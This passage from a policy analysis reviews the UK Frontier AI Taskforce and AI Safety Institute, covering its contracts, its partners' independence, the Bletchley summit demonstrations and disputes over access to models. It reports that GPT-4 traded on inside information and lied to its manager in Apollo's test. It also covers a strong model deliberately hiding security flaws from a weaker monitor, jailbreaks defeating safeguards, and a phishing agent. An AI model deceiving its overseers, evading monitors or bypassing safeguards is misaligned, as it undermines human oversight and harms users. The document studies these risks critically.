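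The AI Safety Institute returned to three of the four contractors within months, again by direct award. Contracts Finder (2024) lists a three-month contract with Faculty worth £1,054,475, more than double the value of its first. It covered four subjects, including spear-phishing (fraudulent messages tailored to a particular victim) and jailbreaking (getting around a model's safeguards). This range is much wider than help for novices, which suggests that DSIT valued Faculty as a general AI research company as well as for one unique capability. Faculty received a further contract, worth £298,630, that November.

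Gryphon's new contract eventually rose to £392,487, more than seven times its first. DSIT's *Analysis and Research to support the UK AISI's AI Safety Programmes* (2024) again stated that nobody else could supply the services. Trail of Bits received £255,600 to evaluate safeguards. The repeat business suggests that officials were satisfied with the earlier work, but it also fits the worry that they had come to depend on a few suppliers.

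In early 2024 the Institute hired two other companies, Pattern Labs and Gray Swan AI, partly to measure what models could do in cyber-attacks. This makes it harder to believe that only one company could have done such work, although perhaps neither was ready in the summer of 2023. The Institute later sought a larger pool of suppliers through DSIT's *AI Safety Institute Commercial Framework*.

It continued to buy outside evaluations even as its own staff grew. In October 2024 it awarded a £2.3 million contract to run a fund for them, saying it needed the fund "to massively increase the number" of evaluations it could use (Contracts Finder, 2025). In July 2025 DSIT agreed a £5 million contract for further research and evaluations.

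### How independent the partners were

Hogarth argued for the Taskforce on the grounds that AI companies should not judge their own models. ARC Evals, now called METR, is a difficult case for that argument because it had tested models for both OpenAI and Anthropic. It still lists its March 2023 work on GPT-4 and Claude among its partnerships with companies.

This experience was also the best reason to choose ARC Evals. A rule against hiring anyone who had worked with an AI company would have excluded it, and perhaps Khlaaf as well. The Taskforce would then have had to learn much of the same work from scratch.

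ARC Evals might hesitate to criticise companies whose cooperation it needed for its next test. Even if ARC Evals was entirely fair, a second evaluation by the same people would be less useful to the government than one by a separate team. If ARC Evals had missed a way to get a dangerous answer out of a model while working with OpenAI, it could easily miss it again when working for the Taskforce.

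ARC Evals was also connected to the Taskforce through Paul Christiano, who sat on the Taskforce's advisory board. IBTimes UK's *Britain's AI task force aims to tackle cybersecurity threats* garbles a rule about purchases involving board members' organisations, which probably kept the members out of those decisions. Such a rule would have limited Christiano's influence over a paid contract, but ARC Evals has no known contract from 2023, and the rule would not have stopped him from influencing an unpaid partnership.

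Other partners have since developed similar ties. Google DeepMind (2025) named Apollo among the outside experts who had tested its models, including Gemini 3, and OpenMined has worked with both Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These later relationships can't themselves have biased the 2023 work, but they show how hard it is for an organisation that specialises in frontier models to avoid the companies that make them. Trail of Bits and Gryphon were better placed to do so because they also had established businesses in cybersecurity and biodefence.

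METR now refuses payment for assessing risks, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest. It still accepts access to companies' models and free use of them, so a company could punish an unwelcome report by withdrawing both. METR has tested some models without their developers' involvement, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek's models, which anyone can download. But the Taskforce was most concerned about closed models, and its partners would depend less on companies' goodwill to test those only if the government could secure its own access and share it with them.

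## The experiments shown at the Bletchley summit

On 1 November 2023, the first day of the Bletchley summit, the Frontier AI Taskforce gave ten-minute demonstrations of the risks of frontier AI, based on its own and its partners' work. The demonstrations covered misuse, harm to society, loss of human control and unpredictable progress. Two days earlier, the Taskforce had predicted that they would be more "compelling and nuanced" than any presentations a government had yet given on the subject.

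Four weeks before the event, Apollo Research wrote in *The UK AI Safety Summit* (2023) that it had proposed something similar. Evaluators would demonstrate a range of risks to delegates, then answer questions alongside researchers who had written about the limitations of such tests. It is unclear whether the ten-minute sessions left time for such questions.

### Demonstrations and measurements

Hogarth wrote in February 2024 that part of the goal had been to "ground the discussion in the evidence". Four days later, the AI Safety Institute (2024) wrote in a fuller account of its approach to evaluations that the purpose was "not to present robust evaluations research". The Taskforce had wanted to show a broad audience what current models could do and what the next ones might do. These aims are compatible, but a delegate who heard a percentage in a short talk could easily have mistaken it for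 a measure of how models behave in general.

If researchers honestly describe the conditions of a demonstration, a single case of a model giving its user a false explanation is enough to prove that such models can do this. To find out how common the behaviour is, researchers would have to take their test cases from ordinary use, or something close to it, and count how often it occurs.

Repeating a demonstration doesn't solve this problem. Suppose a researcher tries a hundred scenarios, finds one in which a model misbehaves, and runs that one 300 times. The 300 runs show how reliably that scenario produces the behaviour, but the other 99 scenarios would matter more to someone deciding whether to use the model.

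The Institute published summaries of the demonstrations on societal harm and loss of control. It also described misuse research done before the summit, but didn't specify how much of it delegates saw. The Institute uses its own name throughout its account, although the Taskforce did the work.

| Area | Experiment | Who carried it out | Link to the summit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Help for novices with cyber-attacks | Trail of Bits and the Taskforce | Research before the summit; unclear whether delegates saw it |
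| Misuse | Ways around safeguards | Faculty and the Taskforce | Research before the summit; unclear whether delegates saw it |
| Misuse | Microbiology questions | The Taskforce | Research before the summit; unclear whether delegates saw it |
| Societal harm | Stereotypes in images and bias in career advice | The Taskforce | Part of a demonstration |
| Loss of control | Phishing by an AI agent | ARC Evals | Part of a demonstration |
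| Loss of control | Insider trading by an AI agent | Apollo Research | Part of a demonstration |
| Loss of control | A weaker model checking a stronger one | Redwood Research | Part of a demonstration |
| Unpredictable progress | Unknown | Unknown | A session took place |

### Misuse by novices and weak safeguards

Trail of Bits studied how much language models would help a novice carry out a cyber-attack. Its experts divided an attack into stages and then into tasks, such as finding a weakness in a program. They scored a model on each task by comparing its performance with an expert's. They concluded that the models then available might make a novice faster or more capable at a limited number of tasks.

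The project estimated the uplift for novices from scores that relied on the experts' judgement. It could not measure the uplift because it had no group of unaided novices for comparison.

The AI Safety Institute also described a test in which a model invented a "highly convincing" person for a simulated social network, and said someone could produce thousands more with very little effort. The test does not show that thousands of fake accounts would change anyone's opinions.

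The Taskforce also compared language models with web search. In many cases both gave people about the same level of information, although the models were sometimes faster. For some uses, a model could coach the user and help when something went wrong. But the models were often wrong, and the Institute thought they might make a novice less capable. It did not say who made the comparison. Faculty is a likely candidate, since the government had hired it to study how models might help novices.

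The Institute credited Faculty with testing safeguards. Simple prompting got past a model's safeguards immediately. More sophisticated methods took a couple of hours, and the Institute thought people with relatively little skill could use them. Sometimes the safeguards did not respond to a harmful request at all. These demonstrations are strong evidence that the safeguards could be bypassed, because an attacker needs only one method that works.

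The Taskforce's own researchers measured how models had changed over time by testing them on the same 101 microbiology questions. Accuracy rose from about 5 per cent to 60 per cent between 2021 and 2023. However, a model that can answer microbiology questions can't necessarily guide someone through laboratory work. The Institute claimed to have "quantitative evidence" for four conclusions about misuse, but these accuracy figures are the only test scores it published for them.

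Models' success rate on apprentice-level cyber tasks has since risen from under 9 per cent in 2023 to around 50 per cent in 2025, according to Digital Watch's *UK report quantifies rapid advances in frontier AI capabilities*. Safeguards have also improved, and finding a "universal jailbreak", a general method for getting around them, now takes several hours instead of minutes. But the Institute still found one for every system it tested, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*.

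### RAND's study of biological attack planning

RAND, another partner, studied whether language models helped people plan a biological attack. Unlike Trail of Bits, it used a comparison group. RAND announced preliminary findings two weeks before the summit in *Could AI Be Misused to Plan Biological Attacks?* (2023). Hogarth had named one of the researchers, Christopher Mouton, when he announced the partnership, but no known source links the study to the Taskforce's programme or to the demonstrations.

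The final results appeared in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024). The researchers formed 12 teams of three people, and each team played attackers in one of four fictional scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and the other two each also had one of two language models. The teams had seven weeks to write a plan, and each member could spend up to 80 hours on the task. They did no laboratory work.

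Four experts in biology and four in security scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). They scored each plan separately for its biology and its practical organisation, discussed their disagreements, and then gave final scores. The researchers combined the two scores into a measure of viability by taking their geometric mean, the square root of one multiplied by the other:

$$\text{viability} = \sqrt{\text{biological feasibility} \times \text{operational feasibility}}$$

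The geometric mean gives a lower score than an ordinary average to a plan that is weak in one respect. For example, one team scored 1.25 for biology and 4.50 for organisation, so its viability score was 2.37 instead of 2.88.

Teams with a language model scored 3.30 on average and teams without one scored 3.52. The 0.22-point difference had a p-value of 0.64, so a gap at least this large would be quite likely to appear by chance if the models made no difference. None of the plans was good enough for an attacker to use.

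The study was too small to rule out a moderate effect. A rough calculation from the published figures gives a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 1.2 points worse with a model to about 0.8 points better. Only four teams worked without a model, so one unusual team, such as the one that spent the first page of its plan disputing the scenario, could noticeably change their average.

The results of three extra teams, all with access to a model, suggest that who was on a team mattered more than the models. Two of the teams had little experience of biology or language models, and their plans came last and third from last. The third was skilled at getting around safeguards and had the highest score of all 15 teams. However, only four experts scored its plan, and they did so without the group discussion that had lowered the other teams' scores by more than half a point on average. Its chat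 records also suggest that it did well on the biology because its members read published research carefully.

Mouton and colleagues at RAND had no team of novices working without a model, so they could not measure how much a model helped novices, the group that most concerned the Taskforce. They also reported that one of the models refused many detailed questions. The results therefore apply to models with working safeguards, and a model without them might have been more useful.

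In March 2024, Walsh (2024) argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that these findings, and similar ones from OpenAI, should not be treated as conclusive. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, also published by RAND, argued that newer models do raise the danger and that flawed safety assessments could create a false sense of security. Their paper challenges the earlier reassuring findings without repeating the experiment, and relies partly on historical cases, including an attacker who taught himself difficult chemistry.

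### Stereotypes and career advice

For the demonstration on societal harm, the Taskforce repeated a study by Bianchi and others, who had found that image generators reproduce and exaggerate stereotypes. It used the same prompts on a wider range of newer models and kept the first 12 images from each, to avoid picking the most shocking ones. The newer models made better pictures but still showed the stereotypes. When asked for "a poor white person", some produced mostly people who were not white.

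The researchers also designed a new test of career advice. They wrote profiles of teenagers with different interests and personalities, then changed only the teenager's sex or the parents' occupations. The model acted as a friend, as it does in some apps, and recommended a career. They chose career advice because it could plausibly affect how much someone earns.

In the published example, the teenager liked French and history. When the teenager's parents were affluent, the model recommended becoming a diplomat 93 per cent of the time and a historian 4 per cent. When the parents were less affluent, the figures were 13 per cent and 74 per cent.

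This is good evidence that information about the parents changed the advice, because the teenager's interests stayed the same. But the Institute published figures for only one profile and did not name the model or give the number of runs. The example may have been one of the most striking. It also doesn't show how often real teenagers tell a chatbot about their parents' jobs, or whether they follow its advice.

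The AI Security Institute has since run surveys and large randomised trials in the UK on the use of AI for companionship and emotional support, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Such trials can measure effects on users, which the 2023 tests could not, but they don't show whether newer models still give different career advice to richer and poorer teenagers.

### ARC Evals' tests of autonomous agents

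The session on loss of control was partly about AI agents, systems that can take a series of actions towards a goal with little human help. The Institute said it worked with METR, formerly ARC Evals, to present some of the group's published and unpublished research at the summit.

*Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) describes the published part of the experiments. Paul Christiano, a member of the Taskforce's advisory board, co-wrote it. The researchers built four agents, three from versions of GPT-4 and one from Anthropic's Claude. In each agent, a program carried out the model's chosen actions on a computer and returned the results to the model so that it could decide what to do next.

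The researchers gave each agent 12 tasks, for a total of 48 runs. The easiest tasks included finding a password in a set of files. The hardest included stealing someone's login details by phishing and adapting another AI model to handle longer texts. The agents could often make a sensible plan and complete many of its steps, but they finished only the easiest tasks. The researchers concluded that these agents were far from able to survive and copy themselves without human help.

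The researchers cautioned that someone could build a more capable agent from the same model by training it further or giving it better tools. They also warned that their tests gave little assurance about the next generation of models.

In the published phishing run, the target was a student who had agreed to take part. The agent researched a different person with the same name and based its email on the wrong information. Human overseers replaced ten refusals, about 6 per cent of the agent's actions, with text agreeing to continue. This suited a test of whether the agent could do the task, since a criminal might find a way around the refusals, but it means the run doesn't show whether the agent would have gone ahead on its own.

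The Institute described a phishing example in which the agent researched the right student but failed to set up an email account. This was probably a different run from the one in METR's published report, perhaps from its unpublished work, because the researchers had supplied an email account in the published run. The Institute mentioned "minimal intervention" by the overseer but did not say whether this included overriding refusals.

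The AI Security Institute has since reported that agents' success rates in its tests of skills needed for self-replication rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025. The Institute cautions that even a perfect score would not necessarily mean a model could copy itself in the real world, or would try to.

### Apollo's trading agent

In the best publicly documented of the summit's experiments, Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research tested whether GPT-4 would trade illegally on inside information under pressure and then mislead its user about having done so. Members of the Taskforce presented the experiment at the summit, according to the BBC's *AI bot capable of insider trading and lying, say researchers*. Fortune (2023) reported that the demonstration included a video.

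The researchers told GPT-4 to manage shares for a fictional investment company. It could trade, send messages or ask an analysis tool for recommendations, and it had a private notepad for its reasoning. They also told it that insider trading, which means trading on confidential company information, was illegal. Then they put it under pressure:

- A message warned that the company was doing badly and needed to make money.
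- A colleague passed on a tip about a merger that was not yet public.
- The prompt included examples of trades that had failed.

The prompt also contained simulated reasons for various actions, including arguments for the trade and warnings that the company might get caught. If GPT-4 traded, it had to explain its decision to its manager.

*GPT-4 Wouldn't Lie to Me . . . Would It?*, a summary of Apollo's paper from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives the results of 300 runs. GPT-4 bought the shares in about 75 per cent of them. In about 78 per cent of those trades, it left the tip out of its explanation. When the researchers then asked whether it had known about the merger, it denied this about 88 per cent of the time. Multiplied together, these rates imply that GPT-4 did all three in roughly half of all runs. The AI Safety Institute put the trading rate slightly lower, at 70 per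 cent, and did not explain the difference.

In one run, GPT-4 wrote in its notepad that it must "mention only the public market data" to its manager. Apollo's researchers treated such passages as evidence that some of the false explanations were deliberate.

They also changed the conditions to see what affected the results.

| Condition | Runs in which GPT-4 bought the shares | Share of those trades in which it hid the tip |
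|---|---|---|
| Original scenario | About 75% | About 78% |
| Instructions discouraged illegal trades | About 8% | About 95% |
| No message about poor performance | 10% | 61% |
| No message about poor performance and no failed trades | None | Not applicable |

The instructions discouraging GPT-4 reduced the share of all runs in which it hid the tip from about 58 per cent to about 8 per cent. The 95 per cent in the second row covers only the runs in which GPT-4 traded, which were rare under these instructions.

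Apollo said in its video that GPT-4 had deceived its users "on its own, without being instructed to do so". This is accurate, but the researchers had supplied the motive and the opportunity. Hobbhahn told the BBC that they had to search for such a scenario, that models would not act this way in most situations, and that the behaviour was "more of an accident" than a consistent plan. The 75 per cent figure comes from one scenario, so it can't be used to estimate how often GPT-4 deceived its users in general.

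Christopher Summerfield, who joined the AI Security Institute as a research director three months after the summit, later criticised this kind of experiment with colleagues there. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compared research on deceptive AI with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. The ape researchers had collected impressive anecdotes, but when the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every session with his chimpanzee, he found that trainers were unconsciously prompting the signs.

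Summerfield and colleagues argued that a model in a scenario like Apollo's might just be following instructions, because it has a goal, such as making money, and the researchers have shown it an unethical way to achieve that goal. They suggested testing the same kind of conflict with a harmless story, for example by instructing a model to recommend one dessert while telling it that another is better. If the model wavered there too, much of what made the original result look sinister would come from the story. They also quoted Apollo's researchers, who had described their result as only an "existence proof".

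Summerfield and colleagues were right that such a scenario reveals little about everyday behaviour, but Apollo's study was more than an anecdote because it counted the results and changed the conditions. The model made no illegal trades without pressure, which is useful evidence about the cause. That evidence would have been stronger if Apollo had also tested several unrelated scenarios. Summerfield and colleagues also noted that none of the main studies they discussed seemed to have gone through formal peer review. According to Apollo Research's *Our research on strategic deception presented at the UK’s AI Safety Summit* (2023), a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, accepted the paper for a talk.

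Later findings make such experiments harder to interpret. In March 2025 Apollo Research reported that Claude Sonnet 3.7 could often recognise tests of this kind. In July 2026 it reported that visible misbehaviour was falling in frontier models, but that companies' training methods were making models more inclined to do whatever they believe will be rewarded. A model that passed the trading test today might be more honest or might have recognised the test.

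### Using one model to check another

Redwood Research studied how people might supervise AI systems that are better than they are at a particular job. One possible method is to have a weaker, more trusted model check the stronger one's work. In Redwood's experiment, a highly capable model wrote computer code and deliberately included security flaws. A less capable model looked for the flaws and missed them about half the time. The Institute called Redwood a partner in this part of the summit session.

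The experiment shows that this kind of supervision can fail, but a miss rate alone is not enough to judge a checker, because a model that flagged every program would miss nothing and still be useless. The Institute's summary gives no false alarm rate. It also describes the experiment as a "simple proof of concept", and a different pair of models or better instructions could have produced a different result.

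Supervisors might also read a model's written reasoning, as Apollo's researchers read GPT-4's notepad. Studies that Summerfield and colleagues reviewed in 2025 suggest this is unreliable. When researchers gave models a hint that changed their answers, the written reasoning often didn't mention the hint. Some people see the omission as an attempt to deceive, but Summerfield and colleagues point out that nobody has established how closely written reasoning should match the process behind an answer.

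### Unpredictable progress

The Institute confirmed a session on "unpredictable advances" in AI but did not publish its content or name the presenters. The best guide to the subject is the UK government's *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI* (2023), a discussion paper for the summit. Christiano and Yoshua Bengio, both members of the Taskforce's advisory board, were among the expert reviewers, though the paper did not represent their views or government policy.

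The paper explains that developers can predict fairly well how much a model will improve at guessing the next word if they train it with more data and computing power. They find it much harder to predict when the model will gain a specific ability. On calculus questions, for example, GPT-3.5 scored below most people, while GPT-4, released a few months later, scored about as well as the median person. Developers and users have also found abilities that pre-release tests missed.

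The Taskforce's microbiology results would have suited this session, but no source shows that they were presented there. In 2026 AISI reported that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete without help was doubling every few months. Recent models had also exceeded its earlier trends, so even forecasters who expect improvement can underestimate its speed.

### What outsiders could check

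The AI Safety Institute said in February 2024 that it kept the details of its methods confidential so that nobody could manipulate the tests, for example by training a model on the questions. There was also good reason to withhold dangerous biological information and successful ways around safeguards. RAND did not name the two language models its teams used.

These reasons apply much less to the work on societal harm. The Institute could have published the teenagers' profiles, the name of the model and the number of runs without helping criminals, while keeping some profiles private for future tests. Other researchers could then have repeated the experiment and checked whether the French and history example was typical.

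Outsiders could check the partners' experiments more easily than the government's own. ARC Evals published its tasks and results but not its agents' code, and some of the work shown at the summit remained unpublished. Apollo published a full technical report and had used GPT-4, which was available to the public. Redwood also published a paper.

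## Access to the companies' models: what was promised and what followed

The Taskforce could study a closed model before its release only if the company that owned it agreed. On 12 June 2023, six days before the government named Hogarth as chair, Rishi Sunak said in his *PM London Tech Week speech* (Sunak, 2023) that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had committed to give "early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes". He expected this to help with building better evaluations and understanding the systems' opportunities and risks.

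Sunak did not say who would receive the access, when, or in what form. "Early" suggests officials would see a model before the public did. "Priority" could mean much less, such as a faster connection to a model already on sale. He joined the two words with "or", so a company could have kept the promise by offering either.

Some press coverage went further than Sunak's words. Morrison wrote in the New Statesman article *Rishi Sunak touts UK AI safety research at London Tech Week* that the companies would offer early access to new foundation models. The Next Web's *UK’s ‘early access’ to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) was more careful, noting a week after the speech that it was still unclear what the companies had pledged to share.

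### How the wording changed

In its press release of 18 June, the UK government kept the phrase "early or priority access" and added that the Taskforce would receive this access, but it no longer named the companies.

The promise had grown by 7 September, when Hogarth wrote in the Frontier AI Taskforce's first progress report that the three companies had "already committed to giving us deep model access", so that his researchers would not be constrained in their work on evaluations. He attributed this commitment to the Prime Minister's announcement, but Sunak had not used the word "deep". Deep access refers to how much of a model testers can reach, while early access refers to when they can use it. A company that lets officials use a chatbot a month before its launch, for example, gives early but shallow access.

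Hogarth may have had private assurances that went beyond the speech, but three weeks later the Financial Times reported that officials were still negotiating. According to Bloomberg Law's *UK Seeks Greater Access to AI Companies’ Technology* (2023), which summarised that report, officials wanted to examine the internal workings of the companies' language models. The companies were reluctant because this could reveal proprietary information or make them targets for cyber-attacks, and nothing required them to agree.

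The two sides had discussed sharing model weights, the numbers that determine how a model turns an input into an output. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model without the company. Anthropic said that handing them over would have "significant security implications", according to Information Age's *UK government calls for AI infrastructure access ahead of global summit* (2023), which also drew on the Financial Times. The company preferred to provide its model through an API, which lets outside programs send requests to a model on the company's own computers. A person close to the talks said that the companies were not being obstructive and had reasonable concerns: "There is no button these companies can just press to make it happen."

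In his next report, on 30 October, Hogarth was more cautious about what the Frontier AI Taskforce had obtained. The Taskforce now described the June promise as "early and deeper access" and said it had been working with the companies since then "to secure" it. The companies had therefore not yet delivered everything Hogarth thought they had promised.

Three days later, at the close of the Bletchley summit, Sunak welcomed the companies' agreement to "deepen the privileged access that the UK has to their models" (UK government, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, 2023). The government published its plan for the AI Safety Institute the same day. In it, the government wrote that the companies had pledged to give the Taskforce priority access, but that ministers would still have to "seek" the same for the Institute so that its researchers could carry out "unhindered safety evaluations".

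These statements are consistent if the Taskforce already had some access and wanted more. But anyone who read only the September report would have thought the question of access was settled. Nobody had published the terms of the companies' promise, so it would have been hard to show that they had broken it.

### What each kind of access is good for

An evaluator's access determines which questions a test can answer.

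| Kind of access | What the evaluator can do | Questions it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Public chatbot or API | Send prompts and read the replies | What could an ordinary user get from the model? How easily can someone get around its safeguards? |
| Version without safeguards | Ask the same questions without refusals or filters | What could the model do if its safeguards failed? |
| Fine-tuning | Train the model further on chosen examples | How much more dangerous could a skilled person make it? |
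| Weights | Run, inspect and alter the model on the evaluator's own computers | What happens inside the model? What could a thief do with it? |
| Training data | Search the material the model learned from | Did the model learn from dangerous material? Had it already seen the test questions? |

The difference between the first two rows matters most for biology and cyber-attacks. If a model refuses to explain how to make a virus more infectious, an evaluator who has only the public version can't tell whether it could have answered. RAND's researchers had this problem when one of their models refused to answer many detailed questions, and ARC Evals' overseers had to replace refusals by hand during the phishing test. A version without safeguards would have made both experiments easier to interpret, but it would have shown less about what a real attacker could do with the product on sale. A thorough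 evaluator would therefore want both versions.

Fine-tuning allows a different test. Matt Clifford explained the technique to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee on 8 November. A company trains a base model on very broad data at great expense, and someone else then trains it a little more on a narrow subject, such as cooking or biology. He said most people do this for harmless commercial reasons, but a criminal could do it too. OpenAI had announced two days earlier that it was making fine-tuning easier for its customers. Hogarth had told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee in September that assessing the risk of cyber-attacks required expertise in fine-tuning and in extending a model's abilities.

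An evaluator who has the weights can also study a model's inner workings directly, which researchers call interpretability. The Taskforce expected to use the Isambard-AI supercomputer for large experiments of this kind, but it would still need a company's permission to study a closed model. Having the weights also makes an evaluator more independent, because someone testing through an API has to trust that the company isn't reading the questions and hasn't changed the model between tests.

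Testing before release concerns only when a model is tested, so a company can combine it with any of the kinds in the table. It gives the company a chance to fix a fault or postpone the launch. This matters especially for open models, whose makers publish the weights, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

Early testing also has a weakness, because the company may keep changing the model afterwards. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (2024) warned of a "bait-and-switch", in which officials test one version and the public gets another that behaves differently. This can happen without dishonesty, since small changes to a product can have unpredictable effects and may override safety features that were present during the evaluation.

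None of the official descriptions of the pledge specified how long the Taskforce would have to test a model. A company could have provided one three days before launch and still given "early access", but the evaluators could have done little in that time. Clifford told MPs that OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4 before its release, mostly with its own staff.

### What the Taskforce had by November 2023

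Clifford gave MPs the clearest account of the access that existed when the Taskforce became the Institute. He said officials needed access "in the form that the public will have", which the companies were already providing, and were not asking for full model weights "at this stage".

Clifford also said that the government had "logging-free access", meaning that the companies would not use its inputs in any future version of a model. An MP had just asked whether a model might learn from the dangerous questions in a government test, and this arrangement would prevent that. The term "logging-free" suggests that the companies would also keep no record of the questions, but Clifford did not say whether they had agreed to that.

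Almost five months after Sunak's speech, the formal agreements with the three companies were unfinished. Clifford called them "hugely complex" because they involved commercial secrets, intellectual property and security, and said the two sides were still negotiating.

The Taskforce therefore most likely had the kind of access in the first row of the table, with some extra confidentiality. It is not public whether any company had also let it use an unreleased model, a version without safeguards or a private means of fine-tuning. The summit demonstrations don't settle this, because Apollo ran the best documented of them on GPT-4, which anyone could already pay to use.

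Clifford defended the arrangement on the principle that governments should be able to test a model in whatever way the public will be able to use it. If a company offers only a chatbot, officials can test the chatbot. If it lets customers fine-tune the model, officials should test fine-tuning too, and if it plans to publish the weights, they need the full model. He called this a minimum and thought many of the companies would say it did not go far enough.

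This is a sensible way to decide what to ask for first, but it assumes that attackers will use a model only as its maker intends. Some will look for ways around the safeguards, which the Taskforce's own research had found took a couple of hours at most. Others may steal the weights, the danger Anthropic cited when it declined to share them. An official who has tested only the chatbot will know little about what a thief could do with the weights. The principle also fits badly with the "deep model access" of September, since the public chatbot is about the shallowest access there is.

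### From the Bletchley agreement to the dispute of 2024

The summit produced a second, broader promise, in which nine companies agreed to work with governments on testing their next models for the most extreme risks before release. Seven of them had already made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. The British government added one of Elon Musk's companies and Mistral, a French company that publishes the weights of its models. The governments were those of the G7 countries, Australia, Singapore and South Korea.

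This promise was clearer than the one in June because it specified testing before release, but it was no more binding. When the MP Dawn Butler asked about it, Clifford said the companies had entered into it in good faith but could in theory "renege and walk away from it tomorrow".

In February 2024 Hogarth announced that the Institute was putting the Bletchley agreement into practice and had started testing models from "leading AI companies" before their release. He did not name any companies or models, or say what kind of access his staff had.

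Press reports that spring were much less favourable. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies the social effects of data and AI, summarised them on 17 May. According to its summary, three of the four major developers had failed to give the AI Safety Institute the pre-release access it had requested to their latest models. The summary did not identify the three. It listed Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic as having promised such access. Sunak had named only three companies in June, and nine had agreed to the Bletchley promise, so it was by then uncertain how many companies owed the AI Safety Institute access.

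Hogarth's announcement and the press reports could both be true, because he had claimed only that testing had begun, and the reports concerned the latest models. A company might have let the Institute test one model in January and released a newer one in April without allowing a test. But the reports are second-hand, and a missing test doesn't show that a company refused outright. The two sides may have disagreed about the method, as Anthropic and the government had over model weights the previous autumn, or run out of time before a launch.

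In its own report that May, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee said it was "concerned" by the reports and that, if they were true, they would undermine the Institute's mission and its ability to increase public trust, according to Computer Weekly. The committee asked the government to confirm which models the Institute had tested before release, how it had tested them, what it found, and whether the developers had changed anything as a result. It also asked the government to name any developer that had refused access in breach of the Bletchley agreement, according to the notice of the report on WiredGov, which republishes official announcements.

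These were the right questions, because with the answers anyone could have compared the models tested with the models released and seen how well the promise was working.

### Access since 2025

In October 2025 Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told Parliament in writing that the Institute had tested over 30 models since November 2023, both before and after release, "in voluntary collaboration" with developers. His figure is good evidence that the arrangement survived the dispute. It would be more informative if it separated tests before release from those after, since the Institute can test a released model without special access from its developer.

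In January 2026 a parliamentarian pointed out that Google DeepMind had let the Institute test its Gemini 3 model before release, and asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their latest models. Narayan replied that the government "does not give a running commentary on models being tested". The Institute's access to a particular model may still become public knowledge, as it did with Gemini 3, but Parliament can't rely on ministers to say which companies have withheld access.

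Companies still have no legal duty to give the Institute access to their models. A change seemed possible in July 2025, when another minister, Feryal Clark, answered a question about compulsory testing before release by saying that the government "will bring forward AI legislation", though she did not say that the legislation would require such tests. When Narayan answered a similar question in April 2026, he said that the vast majority of AI systems should be regulated "at the point of use", meaning where an organisation such as a bank or hospital uses them. He has also described the government's approach to responsible AI development as having three parts: the Institute, a larger industry of private AI testers, and regulation at the point of use.

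Regulating AI where it is used does little to secure access to models before release. A health regulator can check a diagnostic tool when a hospital wants to buy it, but no regulator is involved when someone asks a chatbot for help with a biological weapon. For dangers of this kind, the government relies mainly on the Institute, which needs the companies' consent to get access to their models.

### Voluntary or compulsory access

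Supporters of the voluntary approach can point first to its speed. Sunak had the companies' pledge seven weeks after ministers announced the Taskforce's funding, and the Institute was testing unreleased models within eight months of the pledge. Parliament would have struggled to pass a law and create the powers to enforce it in that time. The Commons committee had recommended including a narrowly focused AI bill in the King's Speech of November 2023, which set out the government's programme for the coming year, but ministers left it out. Even if they had included it, the Institute would probably have begun testing before the bill became law.

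A law would not have removed the practical difficulties either. Officials would still have needed a secure way to hold a company's weights and people who knew what to do with them. Evaluators also benefit from the willing help of a company's engineers, who know how to get the best performance out of a model, and that help is harder to require by law than access.

Britain also has limited power over companies that are mostly American. The Ada Lovelace Institute suggested making access a condition of operating in the UK, a market of nearly 70 million people. A company might accept, or it might release its next model in Britain months after everywhere else. This is why the institute also wanted Britain to align its rules with those of the United States and the European Union.

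The case for compelling companies to give access rests on what happened after they promised it. Five months after the first promise, the government was still negotiating the terms. Within seven months of the second, the press was reporting that most of the leading developers had not kept it. If the reports were right, those developers faced no penalty. Clifford had explained to MPs why this might happen. OpenAI had no serious competitor when it tested GPT-4, but by late 2023 each month of testing delayed sales while rivals caught up. Voluntary promises are least reliable under that kind of pressure, and the company with the most worrying model may have the strongest reason to avoid a test.

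Emran Mian, the senior official who appeared with Clifford, told MPs that a bill was unnecessary because the government had seen no evidence that regulators lacked the powers they needed. His answer concerned harms in areas that already had regulators, such as data protection and competition. It did not address testing before release. That was the Institute's job, and the government had decided that the Institute would not be a regulator.

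Anyone can test a model once it is on sale, but the companies decide whether officials see it in time to prevent harm, and how much of it they see. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which spoke to dozens of people who work on evaluations, found that access usually meant sending prompts through an API, with no view of the training data. Many of the evaluators it spoke to thought that current practice suited companies better than it suited regulators or the public.

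It called for new powers to compel companies to provide models, training data and documentation, and to block the release of models that appeared too unsafe. It compared the existing system to one in which drug companies set the standards for their own trials and regulators could not refuse approval. It argued that testing was meaningless without the power to refuse.

That goes too far, because an evaluator who finds a way around a safeguard can report it, and the company may fix it before launch without being ordered to. The comparison with medicines is also partly an argument against a power to block releases. A drug regulator can refuse approval because clinical trials give it fairly dependable evidence of benefit and harm. The government had said that the AI Safety Institute's evaluations might miss dangerous abilities and could not certify a model as safe, and the Ada Lovelace Institute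 itself doubted how much such tests could establish. An official who blocked a product on this evidence would struggle to defend the decision.

A power to compel access doesn't have this problem, because it only requires that officials be able to look. The case for it is strong. The voluntary system was a good way to start in June 2023, when the Taskforce had one researcher and no tests to run. It became harder to defend as the Institute gained the staff to use better access and as the models it might not see became more capable. Ministers could also have named companies that refused, as the committee requested, without legislation. Doing so would have risked annoying the companies whose cooperation they relied on, which may be why they said nothing.

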